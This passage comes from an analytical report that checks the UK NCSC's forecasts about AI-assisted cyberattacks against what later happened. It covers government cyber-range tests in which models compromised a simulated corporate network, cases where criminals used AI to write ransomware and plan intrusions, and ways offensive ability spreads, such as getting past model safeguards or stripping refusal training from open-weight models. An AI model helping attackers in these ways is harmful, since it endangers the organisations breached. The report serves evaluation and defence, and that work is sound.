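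| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will not appear by 2027 | The NCSC called their development "unlikely" | Borne out so far |

The forecast about phishing is the easiest to check. Low-level workers in scam operations were using ChatGPT every day by late 2024, and the German university trial showed that AI can personalise phishing cheaply. It is less clear how much extra money criminals made from this, but the forecast was about their capability.

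The second judgement looks wrong. By August 2025 Anthropic had described a ransomware seller who apparently could not have written the program's encryption without Claude. In early 2026, as the two-year period was ending, the FortiGate attacker, who had low to medium skill, was using AI to plan routes through victims' networks. Both cases rely on a company's estimate of what the attacker could have done without AI, so they are not quite conclusive.

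The NCSC's 2024 assessment was also inconsistent on this point. A table listed a "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits for less-skilled attackers, but in the text the NCSC expected any gain to be limited to people who were already capable. The table was closer to the truth about malware, but it listed "no uplift" for the same less-skilled attackers in moving through a network.

The NCSC's main mistake seems to have been its view that attackers would need good training data to use AI well, which would favour states with large collections of malware. Criminals instead used general-purpose models that AI companies had already trained. The agency had partly anticipated this, as it saw a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as more sophisticated models spread.

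The ransomware judgement can't be meaningfully tested, because "contribute" doesn't specify how much AI must add. A single ransomware attack that began with an AI-written email would make it true, and there is no reliable measure of how much AI contributes to other attacks.

The NCSC's forecast about automation has held so far. The attack in Google's exploit_agent case was fully automated only up to first access, and Vapor Panda's operators still made the higher-level decisions. The forecast could yet fail in 2027, and whether it does may depend largely on what counts as an "advanced" attack, which the NCSC did not define. An attack that exploits flaws the software's maker has already fixed might not qualify, even if it ran from start to finish without human help.

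### Warnings with and without grades

In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint alert, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk" and urged organisations to act quickly. Martin quotes this sentence from the alert: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

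This warning is harder to check than an NCSC assessment, because it has no probability and doesn't specify what should happen within months. In its 24 November post, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, which fits the warning, but many other outcomes would also have fit it.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave a similar warning with the annual review on 3 November, citing the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick either. His explanation, which was close to the agencies' usual view, was that AI had made it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, but had not created new ways to attack.

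The NCSC graded its forecast about critical infrastructure "highly likely", which means 80–90% on the yardstick, but the headlines omitted that grade. The headline of its press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), described Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and mentioned neither ransomware nor probability. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will" in the headline and "likely", which means 55–75% on the yardstick, in the summary.

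The date and the term "AI-powered malware" are also ambiguous. "By 2028" could mean by the start of that year, then 14 months away, or by its end, then 26 months away. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that queries a model while it runs, as PROMPTSTEAL did, or any program that a model helped to write. Under the second definition, such an attack could already have happened without anyone recognising it.

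### The test behind the December warning

The NCSC issued its next warning on 1 December, based on a test of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. Completing it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

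AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, built in consultation with the NCSC. Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and the models had to find a route that the designers had not intended to create.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the results:

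| Model | Runs solved | Median cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of a technical problem. The fastest solution, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

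Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this one network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage it only about one time in twenty:

0.78¹² ≈ 5%

But twelve attacks on the same network are weak evidence about any other network, because a single unintended weakness could explain all of them.

The range also had no security team to notice the attack and respond, so the results can't show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or caused harm in a live network. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. This slightly weakens the test, because its main strength was that nobody had planted a way in.

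Some of these omissions matter less for small companies. The furniture chain's one IT manager would probably not notice a five-hour attack that began at midnight, so a network without active defenders is fairly realistic for a company like that, though not for a large bank, which has people watching all night. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British corporate networks, particularly those that fell short of its security standards. It also thought such attacks would probably be detectable, and warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

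AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do on a range like this one, but less obviously so for real attacks, where a security team could reduce what the models achieve.

### How the ability could reach criminals

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. A criminal using an ordinary account or someone else's API key would normally face them. The attacker OALABS studied got past Claude's safeguards fairly easily, but Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most powerful models, which have tighter controls. In 2025 the NCSC expected skilled criminals to focus on getting around safeguards and then sell the resulting tools to others. Many ARTEX operators avoided the problem of safeguards by choosing a DeepSeek model.

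Open-weight models are therefore the most likely route. A developer can't withdraw one after releasing the files, and users can often remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best estimate of how long this route takes. AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model of similar ability and compared their release dates. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

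GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best-performing open model. On 70 short tests of particular hacking skills, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The longer lag is probably more relevant to real intrusions, which also require a model to carry out a long plan. But AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

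Neither comparison shows how soon open models will match a sudden jump in ability. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large gains it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April. If the lag stayed constant, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November.

In July the leading open models still seemed some way behind the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, partly on its ability to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for those American models. That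 gap can't be converted directly into a lag in months.

Developers can also lengthen the lag on purpose. In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If other companies did the same, open models could fall further behind in hacking while catching up in everything else, but criminals would need only one capable model whose developer hadn't limited its hacking ability.

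KBY Technologies reports that in December the NCSC used a lag of four to six months for open models and concluded that they would probably have abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test during 2027. AISI's range of four to seven months gives a similar estimate of March to June 2027, counting from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Criminals might start using such a model soon afterwards, because they could connect it to the frameworks they already have.

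Cost is unlikely to hold them back. Even if only one attempt in 50 succeeded against real companies, the model time for each success at the December price would cost about

50 × $168 = $8,400

The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim. Open models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far than the others, so succeeding with it may not be cheap.

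Gangs' weak motive is a better reason to expect a delay. A gang that can still log in with a stolen password gains little from a model that can find an unknown way through a well-protected network. Constantin reports that in the year to August 2026, 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual review began with one of four familiar methods: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications, or attacks on remote services. Gangs also have a limited number of people to negotiate ransoms, and may already have as many victims as they can handle.

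This could change if defenders follow the agencies' advice. As the easy ways in disappear, criminals would have more reason to pay for a model that can find difficult ones. Attackers who want one particular target, such as GTG-50020 in its attempts to reach an unreleased version of Claude, already have a reason to use the best model available.

### Were the forecasts too slow or the warnings too early?

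There's a good case that official forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, at a success rate of 80%, and newer models then improved faster than that, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision makes a large difference over a year:

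doubling every 8 months: 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times

doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

The NCSC's mistaken 2024 judgement about who would gain from AI also anticipated slower change than occurred. The agency did acknowledge in its 2025 assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

It is also reasonable to argue that warnings have exceeded the harm recorded so far. When Horne gave his warning on 3 November, officials had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the discovery of flaws, although the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. In the best-documented case of a criminal using AI to try to reach critical infrastructure, at the water utility in Monterrey, the attempt failed at the password stage. One of the annual review's case studies is an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people. Britain and the EU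 blamed a Russian intelligence unit, and Constantin's account mentions no role for AI.

The two readings are compatible, since the first is mostly about what models can do and the second about what attackers have done with them. The evidence for the first is better because AISI can run the same test on every new model. The second could change a lot in a year because victims report harm late and the period covered by the forecast about critical infrastructure hasn't ended.

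A warning may also look exaggerated later because people acted on it. Martin reports that the British government has tested advanced AI on its own networks in a project called DROMOS, which found "hundreds of potential security issues". If fixing them prevents some attacks, nobody will be able to tell how many.

The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them, but says this is "not a given". The advantage will probably be uneven. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI defences by 2027, and the furniture chain is more likely than a government department to lack them.
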